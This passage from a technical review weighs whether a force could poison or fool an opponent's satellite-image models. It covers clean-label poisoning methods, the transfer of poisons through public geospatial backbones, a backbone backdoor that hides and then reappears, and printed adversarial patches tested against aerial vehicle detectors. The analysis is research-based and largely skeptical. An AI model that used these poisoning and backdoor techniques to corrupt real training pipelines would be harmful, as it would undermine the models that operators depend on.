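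Gradient matching did better than the other attacks, though well below its headline figures. In the benchmark that Schwarzschild and colleagues built for networks trained from scratch, with ε at 8/255, it succeeded in 26 percent of CIFAR-10 trials, and no other attack succeeded in more than 3 percent. Geiping and colleagues ran the same benchmark and got 45 percent on the type of network they had used to build the poisons, but only 8 percent on VGG11, an older design. Building the poisons on several types of network raised the VGG11 figure to 35 percent.

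Differences in sample size explain some of the spread. The 90 percent figure on CIFAR-10 comes from ten targets with eight trained models each, and the ImageNet figure comes from ten targets with one model each. The benchmark uses 100 trials.

### A real object seen from new angles

The experiments so far test the model on the same picture the attacker used in the search, or on test pictures with a digital trigger pasted in. A real attacker would take a new photograph of a truck. Chen and colleagues studied this problem using about 100 photographs of each of 20 real cars, taken as the car turned through a full circle. The attacker got ten photographs of one car from different angles, and the test used the rest.

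Poisons made from one view of the car mostly failed on the others. Flipping and cropping the attacker's photographs during the search, to make the poisons work across views, lowered the success rate. The team concluded that digital changes to a picture are a poor substitute for real changes of view.

Their own remedy was to match the length of the gradient as well as its direction. A trained model already gets correctly labelled pictures right, so their gradients are short, while the target under a wrong label has a long one. Poisons that match only its direction may push too weakly to affect views that the attacker never had. The new formula multiplies the two mismatches:

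D = ‖g_p − g_t‖² × B

In the two-weight example, both sets of poisoned sheds have a B of 0.01. The squared distance to (3, 4) is 13 for the gradient (1, 1) and only 1 for (3, 3), so D is 0.13 for the first set and 0.01 for the second. Minimizing D therefore selects the poisons with the larger gradient.

Without poison, the models misclassified about 1 percent or less of the held-out car photographs as the attacker intended. With 1 percent of CIFAR-10 poisoned and ε at 16/255, they misclassified the following shares.

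| Network | Direction only | Distance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small six-layer network | 30% | 75% | 76% |
| VGG11 | 75% | 77% | 84% |
| ResNet-18 | 82% | 87% | 90% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 67% | 68% | 82% |
| Average | 64% | 77% | 83% |

The team's headline gain of 19.49 percent is the difference in percentage points between the first and last averages, and more than half of it comes from the small network. On ResNet-18, the older formula already reached 82 percent with ten views. The extra views probably helped more than the new formula, and they are also the part a force could most easily supply.

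On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with 0.5 percent of the pictures poisoned, success rose from 48 to 56 percent. One trial on the full dataset reached 99 percent. When the attacker did not know the defender's network, success depended heavily on the surrogate network used to build the poisons. Poisons built on VGG11 worked 61 to 80 percent of the time on three other networks, while those built on ResNet-18 worked only 10 to 41 percent of the time.

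To test changes in background and light, the team photographed a cup, a computer mouse, a tripod, a laptop and a keyboard in two scenes. The attack succeeded on 55 percent of the held-out photographs. The attacker had ten photographs from each scene, so the held-out ones showed new views but familiar backgrounds. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the attack would work on a vehicle that moves to an unfamiliar place.

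Chen and colleagues also used 20 photographs of a bird species to try to make a model misclassify the whole species. With ResNet-18, the attack succeeded on 71 percent of other photographs of the species. An army with hundreds of identical trucks would care more about this result than about the results for single cars. In all of these experiments, the cars, cups and birds were real, but the poison was added digitally, by a program that changed pixels in the training image files.

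### The principle and the pixels

The research on the target carries over fairly well. The car looks the same as ever in the photograph that the defender's model classifies, so the attacker needs no trigger and no access to that photograph. These studies used ordinary photographs taken at close range and did not test overhead imagery.

A force on the ground cannot make the computed pixel changes, because it cannot edit the enemy's files. The changes are fragile even in files. When Chen and colleagues saved the poisoned training pictures as compressed JPEGs, the attack's success rate fell from 90 to 0.07 percent, though the model's ordinary accuracy also fell, from 92 to 84 percent. Slight blurring made no difference. Larger physical changes might survive compression, but they would be different poisons, and these experiments do not show that they would work.

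A correctly labelled photograph of a staged scene could in theory have the right gradient to push a model towards an error, because the cosine formula does not depend on how a picture was made. The formula also does not need ε, the limit that keeps changes to a picture hard to see. Geiping and colleagues note that without this limit the ideal poison is the target itself, placed in the training set under the wrong label. That would not help a force on the ground, because the analyst would see a truck and label it "truck". The force would need a scene that looks like a shed to a person but pushes the model as a mislabelled truck would.

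There is little reason to expect such a scene to arise by chance. In the clean training run, ordinary pictures came to push the model away from the attacker's goal. An odd-looking scene might well have a large gradient because the model handles it badly, but a large gradient can point in any direction. In a network with ten million weights, two directions picked at random have a cosine of around 0.0003. Gradients of related pictures aren't random, so a staged scene might do better. The nearest evidence comes from Souri and colleagues, who raised the success rate from 34 to 63 percent just by choosing which pictures to poison, but their program still altered the pixels of every picture it chose. None of these studies tested whether correctly labelled photographs could do the same without computed changes.

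## Public satellite-image models as a backbone the attacker can also download

Developers of satellite-image software often start from a published backbone, which the force being photographed can also download and use as a surrogate model for building its poisons. Without it, the force would normally have little idea which surrogate to use.

### How the models are made

Developers call these backbones remote-sensing or geospatial foundation models. Each is a network trained once on a huge collection of overhead images so that other people can adapt it. Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues rated 89 of them in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) and found that nearly a third came with no user support beyond the source code.

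*The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* (Cazares, 2026) describes two main ways to train these models. Masked autoencoding hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in from the rest, which requires no labels. The developer then discards the part of the network that reconstructs the image and keeps the backbone. Contrastive learning trains the network to give an image and its caption similar features. Some newer models use self-distillation, in which one copy of a network learns to match another copy's features for a differently cropped version of the same image.

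A user then attaches a small new part, called a head, and trains it on labelled images of whatever they want to find. The user can freeze the backbone, retrain all of it, or keep it frozen and insert small trainable pieces called adapters.

| Model | Developer | Training images | Width of ground per pixel | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SatMAE | Stanford | Sentinel-2 satellites; a colour version uses sharper images | 10–60 m | Yes |
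| Scale-MAE | Berkeley | Colour satellite images | 0.3 m to over 10 m | Yes |
| Prithvi-EO-2.0 | IBM and NASA | Landsat and Sentinel-2 satellites | 30 m | Yes |
| Clay | Clay Foundation | Many sensors | Varies | Yes |
| DINOv3, satellite version | Meta | 493 million images from Maxar, a satellite company | 0.6 m | Yes |
| Remote Sensing Foundations | Google | Sharp overhead images, some with text | 0.1–10 m | No |

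DOFA, another well-known model, accepts images from several kinds of sensor. Unlike the other models, Google's AlphaEarth has not been released. Google instead publishes the features it has computed for the whole globe, at 10 metres per pixel, so an outsider can look up the features of a place but can't compute them for a new photograph.

Only models trained on high-resolution images matter much for finding vehicles. A seven-metre truck fills about 2 percent of one Prithvi pixel, but it is about 12 pixels long in the images used to train Meta's satellite model. Meta released that model under a commercial licence, and anyone can find the weights of its largest version, which has about seven billion parameters, on the public Hugging Face page *vit 7b patch16 dinov3.sat493m*.

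### Which backbone would an army use?

Civilian uses of these models are well documented. In May 2026, NASA reported that Australian researchers had run a compressed version of the Prithvi model on a satellite and on the International Space Station to detect floods and clouds. The researchers chose Prithvi partly because it was open source. They can give it a new task in orbit by sending up only a small extra decoder.

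Military use of these public models is mostly unknown. MeriTalk reported that NGA has accredited two AI models for imagery work, one of them within Maven, and has introduced a standard form for describing such models. The backbones of Maven's models do not appear to be public. Agencies also buy analysis from companies such as Maxar, which sells AI-powered products to the US government, so a supplier may sometimes choose the backbone.

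A secretive agency has a good reason to use a published backbone. Cazares, who works for Google's public-sector business, points out that the company training the backbone never needs to see the user's labels or learn what the user is looking for. This keeps the labels secret, but how the model computes features is public.

An agency could also train its own backbone. Wickrema, Mace and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, trained backbones on more than a million full Maxar scenes, about ten times as many pixels as Meta's satellite set (*Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models*, 2025). They found that adding images kept improving the models, while making the network bigger hardly helped. An organisation with a large private archive therefore has a reason to train on it. *Why the U.S. Must Build the Ultimate Multi-Modal Foundation Model*, an opinion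 article in The Cipher Brief, proposes that American intelligence agencies train such a model on all the data they hold, including data from sensors other than ordinary cameras.

A defender who wants a public backbone may not pick one made for satellite images. *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* (Agrawal, Sathish and Nambiar, 2026) compared 14 frozen public backbones on five collections of overhead scenes, using simple classifiers trained on a tenth of the images. The ordinary version of DINOv3, which Meta trained on pictures from the web, did best on average. The satellite version did worse than the ordinary one on every collection, by up to 22.5 percentage points when the classifier was a single trained layer. Yet satellite training helped three of the other four models in the comparison. The classifiers gave each scene one label, such as "parking lot" or "storage tank", so the ranking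 might differ for a detector that looks for single vehicles.

An attacker who guesses that the defender uses a public backbone still has many to choose from. How much a wrong choice matters depends on how well poisons made for one backbone transfer to another.

### Why poisons fail on another network

A collision in one network often doesn't hold in another, even if both were trained on the same pictures and are about equally accurate. Making the poison collide with the target in many surrogates at once helps only partly. Zhu, Huang and colleagues tried this in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* and found two problems. First, the poison has to match the target in all of the hundreds or thousands of features each network computes, and the optimization often achieved this by drawing the target into the poison. When the target was a fish and the poisons were pictures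 of hooks, one hook picture acquired a visible fish tail and another almost a whole fish, which a labeller would notice. Second, the poisons still tended to fail on networks outside the surrogate set.

### Surrounding the target

Zhu and colleagues responded with the convex polytope attack, which uses several poisons and lets each lie further from the target, as long as together they surround it. The polytope is the solid shape whose corners are the poisons, so two poisons form a line segment and three form a triangle.

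The attack relies on a simple fact about the last layer of a classifier. Suppose the attacker wants the model to call a truck a shed. For any picture with features z, let

s(z) = w · z + b

be the "shed" score minus the "truck" score, where w and b are numbers that training sets. If the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, z_t = Σ cⱼzⱼ, with no negative weights and all the weights adding up to 1, then

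s(z_t) = Σ cⱼ s(zⱼ)

The target's score is the same weighted average of the poisons' scores. If training makes every poison score as a shed, the target must too, so the attacker doesn't need to know where the boundary will end up.

In an invented example with two features, the target lies at (3, 3), halfway between two poisons at (1, 3) and (5, 3). Any straight boundary that puts both poisons on the shed side puts the target there too. In the defender's network, the same poisons might land at (1, 2) and (4, 3) while the target stays at (3, 3). The target is then about 0.3 units from the line between the poisons but 1 unit from the nearest poison, so the attack has more room for error than a collision would.

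To find the poisons, the program minimises

Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ fᵢ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²

where fᵢ(t) is the target's features in surrogate i, xⱼ is poison j, and the weights cᵢⱼ can differ from one surrogate to the next. Dividing by ‖fᵢ(t)‖² stops a surrogate with large feature values from dominating the sum. No pixel may change by more than ε. The program alternates between finding the best weights for the current poisons and changing the pixels slightly to reduce the total. It also switches off random parts of each surrogate in every round, a technique called dropout, which imitates having many more networks.

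Zhu and colleagues tested the convex polytope attack on CIFAR-10. The defender retrained only the last layer, on 500 pictures, and five of the 50 ship pictures were poisons meant to make the model classify a frog as a ship. The poisons were built using 18 surrogate networks of six designs, then tested on eight other networks. Six of these shared a design with the surrogates but had different weights, and two had new designs. The attack succeeded nearly half the time or more on most of the eight networks, while feature collision with the same surrogates never succeeded more than half the time on any of them.

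The attack could change each pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness scale, a generous limit, and its success depended on how the defender trained. When Schwarzschild and colleagues reran the attack against the same network the attacker had used, it succeeded 88 percent of the time. The rate fell to 19 percent when they used a more common training method and randomly flipped and cropped the pictures.

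### Aiming for the middle

The convex polytope search has no reason to continue once the target is barely inside the shape. The target then tends to sit near the edge, and a small difference between networks can put it outside. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, fixed this by giving all k poisons the same weight:

Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ fᵢ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²

The program now moves the poisons until their average matches the target. It no longer searches for weights, which had taken most of the time, so 4,000 rounds took 47 minutes instead of almost 17 hours.

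In the ship and frog test, Bullseye Polytope's success rate after 800 rounds averaged 42.5 percent across the eight networks, compared with 37.25 percent for Convex Polytope. With ten poisons, which made up a fifth of the ship pictures, the rates were 57.75 and 51.25 percent. A version of Bullseye Polytope that made fuller use of dropout averaged 41 percent over all 90 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes.

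Success rose from 4.5 percent with a pixel-change budget of 0.01 of the brightness scale to 40 percent at 0.05, then stayed at about that level up to 0.3. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute most failures to correctly labelled frog pictures in the training set that lay close to the target, and bigger changes to the ships could not pull the target away from them. This is discouraging for a force that hopes to make up for its lack of precision with large changes in paint.

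The attack can also target an object seen from several sides if the program replaces fᵢ(t) with the average features of several photographs of the object. In tests on real cars, this raised success on unseen views to about 50 percent, over 16 points more than with a single photograph, without extra poisons.

All these surrogates were trained on the same 48,000 pictures as the defender's network. When the attacker's and defender's networks were trained on different halves of the collection, both polytope attacks succeeded only 20 to 25 percent of the time. An army's stand-in for a secret model would probably differ from it more than these networks differed from each other, since both halves came from the same collection of small photographs.

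### What a shared backbone changes

Schwarzschild and colleagues' standard test with a frozen backbone shows how much having the exact weights helps the attacker. The attacker had a single surrogate and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Aghakhani and colleagues later tried the same poisons on more networks, including one with the surrogate's architecture but different weights.

| Defender's frozen backbone | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Bullseye Polytope |
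|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: the attacker's own network | 22% | 33% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10: same design, different weights | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10: four other designs | 4–7% | 4–8% | 6–9% |
| TinyImageNet: the attacker's own network | 49% | 14% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet: two other designs, average | 2% | 1% | 10.5% |

Knowing the network's design barely helped the attacker here. Bullseye Polytope fell from 85 to 10 percent when only the weights differed, hardly better than its results on unfamiliar designs. Before public foundation models, an attacker could perhaps have guessed the defender's design but not the weights. If the defender downloads a published backbone and freezes it, the attacker can download the same weights.

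The attacker can then compute in advance the features that the defender's model will use, as in the 2018 dog and fish test, where feature collision succeeded every time. One public land-mapping model, Hugging Face's *betaearth-dinov3-vitl16*, uses a backbone this way. It freezes Meta's satellite backbone and trains only 2.1 million of 304 million parameters. The attacker can also prepare for several candidate backbones at once. If the defender's backbone is among them, the attack doesn't have to transfer to an unseen network, though each extra candidate makes the search harder.

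Even then, the attacker doesn't know the defender's other training images, which may keep the target in its proper class. Nor does the attacker know how the defender will resize images, adjust their colours or read the features. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, used a single summary vector for most of their backbones, but also tried averaging the features of all the patches in an image. Poisons that surround a target in one of these sets of features may not surround it in the other.

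Full retraining makes clean-label poisoning harder but doesn't rule it out. Convex polytope almost never succeeded against full retraining when Zhu and colleagues applied it only to the final features. When they made the poisons surround the target at several depths in the network, the attack succeeded more than 60 percent of the time on every network that shared a design with the surrogates. It still failed almost completely on GoogLeNet, whose design is very different. With dropout added, Bullseye Polytope beat convex polytope by nearly 27 percentage points on average in this setting, but it never transferred to GoogLeNet either.

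Adapters probably fall in between, because they alter the features but leave most of the backbone's weights unchanged. None of these teams tested clean-label poisons against adapters. With a private backbone, the attacker would again face the conditions in the lower rows of the table.

All the figures in the table come from small everyday photographs. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent test on overhead images, with poisons built on one satellite backbone and tried on another. Agrawal and colleagues found large differences between satellite backbones, which suggests that the backbones' features also differ a lot and that poisons may well transfer poorly between them.

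### Tampering with the backbone itself

An attacker with a different kind of access could publish a backbone that is already corrupted. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent attack of this kind, which leaves the defender's own training images clean, and tests it on overhead images.

The attacker first computes a faint trigger pattern, using several models fine-tuned to imitate what the defender might do. Next, the attacker trains the backbone to do the ordinary task well and also to put any image with the trigger into a chosen class. Finally, the attacker trains it further to suppress the backdoor, so the published model seems harmless. When the defender fine-tunes the model on clean images, the backdoor comes back.

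In one test, the attacker prepared the backbone with images from RESISC, a collection of overhead scenes. The defender then retrained the whole network on UC Merced, a different collection. The trigger was meant to make the model classify any scene as a parking lot. The last column counts only scenes of other kinds that the model classified as parking lots with the trigger but not without it.

| Backbone | Accuracy on normal images | Called "parking lot" with the trigger | Changed to "parking lot" by the trigger |
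|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89% | 94% | 87% |
| CLIP | 92% | 61% | 49% |
| DINOv2 | 91% | 56% | 40% |

The best earlier attack changed only 18 percent of scenes on ResNet-50. Two standard detection methods missed the backdoor in all five ResNet-50 backbones tested, although a specialised tool found and largely repaired it in CLIP models. The attacker has to anticipate the defender's task. In a test on digit images, the trigger almost stopped working when the defender fine-tuned on a different style of digit.

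These are strong results on overhead scenes, but they provide little evidence about staging, because the attacker must train a backbone and get the enemy to adopt it, which can't be done by arranging vehicles. The researchers also added the trigger to the image files, so they did not test whether a painted or printed version would work.

A force might hope to influence a backbone without tampering with any images, by staging scenes that appear in the satellite images its makers collect. MITRE's collection amounts to about four billion image pieces 512 pixels wide, so 100 staged scenes, at one piece each, would make up only one piece in 40 million. Masked autoencoding also uses no labels, so a staged scene could not exploit a correct label during this training.

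### What the photographed force gains

With a public backbone, the force could photograph its own vehicles from above, compute their features and see which other objects they resemble. This test would be informative if the defender used the same backbone. Agrawal and colleagues found that the better a frozen backbone separated the classes, the more accurate a simple classifier was when it compared features directly. On four of the five collections, ranking the backbones by class separation gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The force could learn from its test that a certain paint scheme moves a truck's features towards another class, at least in images from its own camera.

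The force can work out which features its scene should produce much more easily than it can produce them, because it still can't set the pixel values. The 85 percent result in the table required both the right weights and control of the pixels, and a force that stages scenes has at best the right weights.

In a polytope attack, no single photograph has to match the target, but the poisons together have to enclose it in feature space or come close. Five poisons can enclose only a four-dimensional region, and the 304-million-parameter version of Meta's satellite backbone computes 1,024 features, so the chance that a target would fall inside by luck is practically zero. Enclosing any volume in that space would take at least 1,025 poisons. A near miss can be enough, but the digital attack computes its poisons to get that close. Whether a force staging scenes could do so with paint and a stand-in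 model is untested.

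## What the camera, the air and the processing leave of a designed pattern

Sunlight, air, a lens, a sensor and several rounds of software come between a painted surface and a training picture. Some of these weaken a pattern slightly, and others can erase it.

### Paint, light and air

No paint or printer can produce every colour a program might choose. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tested one printer by printing a chart of 216 colours and scanning it. The median error was 14.4 on a standard scale of perceived colour difference, where a difference of 1 or 2 is barely visible. Changing a mid-grey by 8/255, a common limit for digital poisons, moves it by only about 3 on that scale. The chart included vivid colours beyond the printer's range, so muted colours would probably print more accurately.

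An attacker who has measured the printer can design a pattern within its limits, and the pattern may lose little effectiveness. Shrestha and colleagues designed two square patterns for the roof of a vehicle, one using only colours the printer had produced and the other using an idealised palette. In simulated aerial pictures, the printable pattern worked better than the idealised one against three of six models that assign every pixel to one of a fixed list of classes. It worked worse against two of four object detectors, and against a model that looks for whatever the user types in.

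Lighting alters the pattern more than printing does. Direct sunlight on a flat roof varies with the sine of the sun's height above the horizon, so it falls by 42 percent when the sun drops from 60 to 30 degrees. The difference in brightness between light and dark paint shrinks by the same percentage. Exposure settings and later corrections can undo much of a uniform change like this, but not a shadow across half the roof or glare from a shiny surface.

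Haze scatters some of the light from the ground out of the camera's view and adds stray light. If the air lets 80 percent of the light through, a difference of 8 brightness steps between two areas of paint reaches the sensor as 6.4. Software can stretch the contrast again, but this also amplifies the sensor's noise. The lens and any movement during the exposure spread each point of light over neighbouring pixels.

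### What one pixel averages

Each pixel records the average brightness of the ground it covers. Suppose the attacker paints a roof with stripes 7.5 centimetres wide, alternating between brightness 0.3 and 0.7. A pixel that covers 30 centimetres takes in two stripes of each kind and records 0.5, the same as for plain grey paint. Stripes 30 centimetres wide would show up perfectly if they lined up with the pixels, but if they were offset by half a pixel, every pixel would again record 0.5. The attacker doesn't control the alignment, and would need stripes about 60 centimetres wide to be sure that some pixels came out fully light and others fully dark.

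Shrestha and colleagues express this limit as

ρ = Rg/s

where R is the number of texels (the small squares of colour in the digital design) along one side of a panel, g is the ground sample distance, or the width of ground each pixel covers, and s is the width of the panel. The result, ρ, is the number of texels in each direction that share one pixel. Their panel was 2 metres wide with 256 texels along each side, and they designed it for a low-flying drone with a ground sample distance of 5.6 centimetres. The table compares this with xView's 30 centimetres.

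| | 5.6 cm per pixel | 30 cm per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the panel in pixels (s/g) | 36 | 6.7 |
| Texels per pixel in each direction (ρ) | 7.2 | 38.4 |
| Texels averaged into each pixel (ρ²) | 51 | 1,475 |
| Pixels covering the whole panel | About 1,280 | About 44 |

A design with 65,536 texels covers about 44 pixels in the satellite image, and the pixels at its edges blend the design with the surrounding roof.

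A pattern may need more detail than that. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) studies adversarial patches, which are visible patterns computed to mislead a finished model. The patches hid people from a detector, but in digital tests they had little effect with fewer than about 1,000 blocks of colour. The 2-metre panel covers that many pixels at 5.6 centimetres per pixel but far fewer at 30. A large roof would cover enough even at 30 centimetres. The figure comes from pictures of people at close range and may differ for trucks seen from above.

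Bagley and colleagues also found that building patches from coarser blocks partly counters the mixing of neighbouring colours caused by distance and resizing. In the digital test, their best patch cut the detector's average precision to 16 percent, compared with 25 percent for an earlier design. The coarser patches also did better in most physical tests, with the patches displayed on a screen 2 to 9 metres from the camera. All the patches tended to become less effective with distance.

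Shrestha and colleagues measured the effect of height in their simulation. The table covers near-vertical views and the model they used to design the pattern. The panel widths are calculated from the simulated camera's focal length.

| Height of the camera | Width of the 2 m panel in pixels | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 75–47 | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 47–36 | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 36–28 | 7% |
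| 50–63 m | 28–23 | 4% |

Each row is based on 55 to 68 pictures, all of the same three vehicles. Even so, the attack had almost stopped working when the panel was still more than three times as wide, in pixels, as it would be in a 30-centimetre satellite image. Across all heights, success also fell with viewing angle, from 29 percent within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Time of day mattered less, with success ranging from 11 to 17 percent.

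In another simulated test with a 1.2-metre pattern, the team compared a pattern whose pixels could all be set freely with one that had to be smooth, printable, coarse enough for the camera and close to an ordinary-looking cargo marking. Together, these limits reduced the number of adjustable values from 196,608 to 378 and the attack success rate from 4.2 to 0.1 percent.

### From the sensor to the training set

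Software can merge a satellite's sharp grey image with its coarser colour image, whose pixels are typically four times as wide. A merged 30-centimetre image therefore takes its colour from pixels about 1.2 metres wide, and a 2-metre panel covers fewer than two of those in each direction. The panel's light and dark areas may still show at 30 centimetres, but a detailed colour pattern blurs into one or two tints.

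Colour correction changes the brightness and tint of whole areas, but map projection does more damage to fine detail. The software moves every pixel to its correct place on the map. The new pixel grid doesn't match the old one, so each new value is usually a blend of several old values. Blending reduces the differences between neighbouring pixels, and most of a computed perturbation consists of such differences.

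JPEG compression saves space by discarding faint, fine detail. It almost stopped the attack by Chen and colleagues, even though their poison did not have to pass through a camera to reach the model.

Resizing can be just as destructive. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) pasted a computed patch into a satellite image, where it caused many false detections. When they shrank either the patch or the image to 89.5 percent of its size, the effect disappeared. They then designed a patch to withstand random resizing, but it did no better. Developers often resize training pictures by more than this.

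### A budget of 8/255 beside a change of light

Ordinary changes between two passes of a camera are much larger than a budget of 8/255, or about 3 percent of the brightness scale. A roof's brightness of 0.5 when the sun is at 60 degrees falls to 0.29 at 30 degrees before any correction, a drop of 54 steps out of 255.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, had to allow for such changes when they designed patches for real cars. They randomly shifted the patch's brightness by up to a tenth of the scale (about 25 steps), changed its contrast by up to 20 percent, and added noise of up to a tenth of the scale to individual pixels. They chose these ranges to imitate printing errors and outdoor light, and did not measure them between passes.

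These comparisons make a faint pattern seem less likely to survive than it is. An even change of light alters neighbouring pixels by similar amounts, which preserves much of the difference between them, and a trained model may largely ignore such a change. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether faint patterns can survive being photographed. They changed every pixel of ordinary photographs by at most 16/255, printed the results on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. A large fraction of the pictures still fooled the model, although they had made no allowance for the printer or the camera.

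This is the best evidence that a faint pattern covering a whole image can survive printing, uneven light and a lens. But the conditions were favorable. The phone pointed almost straight at the page under normal indoor lighting, and software used markers on the page to crop and stretch each photograph back to the original picture's size, so the pattern returned to nearly the same pixel grid. The researchers also knew the model's weights, and the model had already finished training.

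### Printed patterns seen from the air

The first tests of overhead patches were digital. *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2018) describes patches designed in physical dimensions and pasted into satellite images at the scale set by the ground sample distance. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues tried to hide aircraft from a detector by pasting patches onto planes in aerial and satellite images. They compared the patches with random noise of the same size.

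A patch a tenth as wide and a tenth as high as the box around the plane cut average precision to 37.8 percent, while noise of the same size left it at 94 percent. Doubling the patch's width and height cut average precision to 5.6 percent, but noise of that size also cut it to 52.3 percent. Patches beside the plane had much less effect. So did a less colourful version of the small patch, which suggests that coarse colour pixels could weaken such a patch in satellite images. Adhikari and colleagues expected a printed patch to work about as well as the digital ones, but they did not test one.

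Du and colleagues reported the clearest success with real vehicles. They trained a car detector on overhead pictures and designed patches with full knowledge of its weights. They printed the patches on coated paper and tested them with three real cars. One design was a roof patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, and the other was a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long, laid on the ground around the car. The team filmed one site from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and the other from a drone at 60 metres.

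The next table shows how much the patches reduced the detector's confidence that an object was present. The physical ranges cover different cars, and light and movement also varied on the street.

| Site and patch | Computed patch, digital | Random pattern, digital | Computed patch, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, on the roof | 71% | 29% | 66–80% |
| Street, around the car | 81% | 22% | 25–57% |
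| Car park, on the roof | 88% | 51% | 25–79% |

On the street, the roof patch worked about as well in print as on the computer. The car park results are harder to interpret because the team did not report printing a random pattern for comparison. Two of the three cars there had their scores fall by 25 and 49 percent, no more than the drop a random pattern caused in the digital test. This comparison is rough because the digital and physical measures differ slightly.

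Shrestha and colleagues show why it matters to compare a designed pattern with a plain one. In their simulation, 50% to 90% of the recorded object-detector failures also occurred with a plain decal of the same size. The designed pattern raised the failure rate by at most 2.6 percentage points.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared new digital results with physical results for the same designs. On street pictures, a roof patch cut average precision from 56 to 6 percent, compared with 20 percent for a random pattern. They also varied how strongly their program penalised abrupt colour changes in the strips around the car. The detector's confidence fell by 33 percent with no penalty, 81 percent with a moderate penalty and 47 percent with a very heavy one, so the best patterns were fairly smooth but still had some detail.

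All eleven of Woo and Lee's physical scores match those of Du and colleagues, whose paper the table's caption cites, and so do the numbers of video frames, so these results are not a second field test. Shrestha and colleagues nevertheless count them as independent evidence that patches lose strength in the physical world. Woo and Lee do offer an explanation for the weaker performance of the strips. A roof patch keeps its position on the car as the car moves, while a pattern on the ground depends on exact placement and on nothing covering part of it.

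Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic about patterns placed around a target rather than on it. In *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, they report strong physical results against aerial detectors and good transfer between detectors. If these results hold widely, a force could leave its vehicles unpainted and change only the ground beside them.

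Hartnett and colleagues got the opposite result in the Californian desert. They put patches on a Jeep and on the ground along its route, and filmed 22 videos from a drone, mostly from about 120 metres. The patches were printed in several sizes and materials, including sheets of paper 1.2 metres square. The team tested four versions of a widely used detector, three of them fine-tuned on overhead images, and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

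The team then looked for a mistake in its procedure. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches caused false detections, so the prints were usable. A patch pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked, which ruled out the scenery as the main cause of the failure. Phone photographs of patches on the Jeep did not work, and the team suspected differences in scale and lighting.

Scale was certainly a problem. One patch was 160 pixels wide in satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels, so it would have measured 48 metres across on the ground. The team printed it at 1.2 metres, about 40 times smaller. The detectors were also weak. The one fine-tuned on xView scored 0.05 on mean average precision, against 0.28 for the winner of the xView competition. The test shows how easily a patch fails outside the conditions it was designed for, but it is weak evidence about patches made for the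 right size and camera.

Du and colleagues had much better conditions. Their program designed the patches using at least 500 photographs from each site, taken from the same heights as the later test, and scaled each patch to its real size on the ground. A force could design patches for its own depot in the same way, but it wouldn't know how high the enemy's next camera would fly.

The newest physical test is small and falls between these two. Shrestha and colleagues printed their pattern, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each with and without it, from close enough to imitate a camera at drone height. They took 24 pairs of pictures, 21 of which imitated heights covered by the simulation. In those 21 pairs, the detector found the vehicle in every picture without the pattern, and the pattern didn't hide it in any of the others.

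With no successes in n independent trials, the upper limit on the true success rate at 95 percent confidence is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which gives 0.133 for n = 21. The simulation had predicted a success rate of 0.121, so the result is compatible with the prediction. If the true rate were 0.121, 21 independent trials would all fail about 7 percent of the time. The trials were not fully independent either, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. Counting each position as one trial would raise the upper limit to about 0.35.

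The pattern did succeed once, in a picture taken from closer range to imitate a height below those in the simulation. That fits the simulated trend, but one picture can't establish a success rate. Scale models also don't reproduce haze, the aircraft's motion or the surface of a full-size vehicle.

### Why a patch is not a poison

All these tests use evasion attacks, in which the attacker shows a pattern to a trained model to cause an immediate mistake. The patches make large changes in a small area, while a typical digital poison makes faint changes across the whole picture and has to take effect through training. If the camera and the software can defeat a bold patch, they would probably erase most of a faint poison too.

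The inference is weaker for a staged scene, because paint doesn't have to be faint. A pattern that fails to hide a truck might also still affect training, since training on a picture can shift a model's weights slightly without changing its prediction. Conversely, a pattern that works as a patch isn't necessarily a good poison. Du and colleagues designed theirs to lower a detector's confidence, while a poison has to produce particular features or a particular gradient.

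Digital poisons also differ because the program computes each one for its own picture. Shrestha and colleagues tested how much this matters, using simulated patches of the same size on 24 pictures. Some patches had to work on every vehicle and from every height, and others only in a single picture. The last column gives the share of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch that the model stopped recognising as part of a vehicle.

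| Patch | Attack success rate | Vehicle pixels lost outside the patch |
|---|---|---|
| One printable patch for all pictures | 42% | 3% |
| One patch for all pictures, any colours | 58% | 6.5% |
| A printable patch for each picture | 100% | 26% |
| A patch for each picture, any colours | 100% | 47% |

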